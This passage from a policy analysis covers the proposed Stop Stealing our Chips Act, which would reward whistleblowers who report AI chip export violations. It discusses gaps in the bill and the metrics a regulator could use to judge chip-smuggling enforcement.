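The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations to BIS. It is modelled on a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme for reports of securities fraud. A House committee sent its version of the bill to the full House in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed its own version unanimously in May, and that bill was still pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists three export control bills in the annual defence bill. The Act is not one of them, so it may need a separate House vote.

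The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let the Commerce Department award whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fine it collects. Foreign citizens would qualify, which matters because much of the smuggling happens outside the United States. People could report anonymously, although the department could require them to identify themselves before it paid them. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would also have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days (the sponsors' press release says 30).

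Employers could not punish whistleblowers for lawful reports. A fired employee could sue for reinstatement, twice the lost pay and legal costs. To discourage false reports, the bill would require people seeking awards to submit their information under penalty of perjury.

The SEC's results suggest that rewards can attract useful information. By late 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, or about $5 million each. Each award is 10 to 30 percent of a penalty, so Grunewald and Fist infer that the whistleblowers' reports contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. *Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a figure of more than $6 billion over a decade. Neither estimate shows how much the SEC would have collected without the whistleblowers.

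The rewards would be largest for information about companies that can pay large fines. If BIS collected a $100 million fine from an American server maker, the whistleblower could receive $10 million to $30 million. A Malaysian warehouse worker who exposed a shell company with no assets might receive nothing, unless BIS also fined the seller. The bill says the programme should also reward information that leads to forfeiture of property, but it calculates awards only from fines. Congress could fix this by adding to awards a share of the value of any servers the government seizes.

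Another problem is that compliance staff and internal auditors, who may be the first to notice diversion, generally can't receive an award under the bill for information they obtained through their jobs. One exception applies if they told a senior compliance officer or certain others at the company at least 120 days earlier. The 120-day wait gives the company time to fix the problem, but it is too long for smuggling cases. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers left for China within a few weeks.

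The bill has two other exceptions, for obstruction of an investigation and for conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". The second makes sense for securities fraud, but sending chips to China may be very profitable for the company and do no financial harm to anyone. If the exception also covered harm to national security, compliance staff could report an imminent shipment without giving up a possible award.

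Grunewald and Fist also recommend *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. The United States already allows these for fraud against the government under the False Claims Act. In the 2022 financial year, they made up about 70 percent of cases under the act and 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered. The Senate's whistleblower bill doesn't include them. They could help when BIS is reluctant to pursue an influential company, but honest sellers might have to defend themselves against weak cases brought by people hoping for a share of the penalty.

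### Which results should a regulator measure?

The number of inspections or completed forms shows how busy a company is, but not whether it knows where its chips are. A regulator could ask for these measures instead:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a company could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips accounted for | Chips that an officer, independent auditor or signed location check has confirmed in the past six months, divided by chips delivered | Count chips that only the customer says are there |
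| Time to resolve a red flag | Days from when an employee notices the red flag until the company has evidence that settles it or drops the sale | Close cases on the buyer's word |
| Silent chips found within 14 days | Chips confirmed at a known site, divided by all chips that went silent | Accept "under repair" as an answer |

Averages can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a seller has ten red flags. Nine are on orders for one eight-chip server each, and the seller resolves each of these in two days. The tenth is on an order for 2,400 chips and has been open for 200 days. The median time is two days, but 97 percent of the chips are in the unresolved order. The regulator should ask for the results by number of chips as well as by number of orders, and examine the oldest cases itself.

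The amount of smuggling that investigators detect is hard to interpret as a measure of success because it depends on both how much smuggling happens and how much of it they find. Epoch AI estimated that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025 and that 25 percent of them were detected, which implies about 70,000 detected chips. The table uses invented figures to show four possible outcomes for the following year.

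| What changes | Chips smuggled | Share detected | Chips detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling halves | 140,000 | 25% | 35,000 |
| Investigators find less of it | 280,000 | 12.5% | 35,000 |
| Smuggling grows and smugglers hide it better | 350,000 | 10% | 35,000 |
| Better checks deter some smugglers and catch more of the rest | 200,000 | 50% | 100,000 |

Detected smuggling falls by the same amount in the first three, although actual smuggling falls in one, stays level in another and grows in the third. In the last, detected smuggling rises even though the checks are working. A regulator judged by the number of chips it finds might therefore look worst while its work is improving. Long delays between a shipment and an indictment also make trends harder to interpret, because a fall in cases in 2027 may partly reflect what smugglers did in 2024.

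BIS could get a more consistent measure by visiting a random sample of registered sites every year, using the same methods each time. If the share of missing chips fell from 6 percent to 2 percent across enough sites, less diversion would be a likely explanation. The visits would still miss chips that were never registered, and smugglers might get better at preparing for them.

BIS could also track the prices and waiting times for smuggled chips in China, which don't depend on how many smugglers it catches. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. A large rise in the price premium and longer waits would suggest that smuggling had become harder. But the premium could also rise because Chinese companies wanted more chips, or fall because the United States approved more H200 exports. BIS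 would need to compare these figures with the results of its random visits before giving credit to sellers' due diligence.
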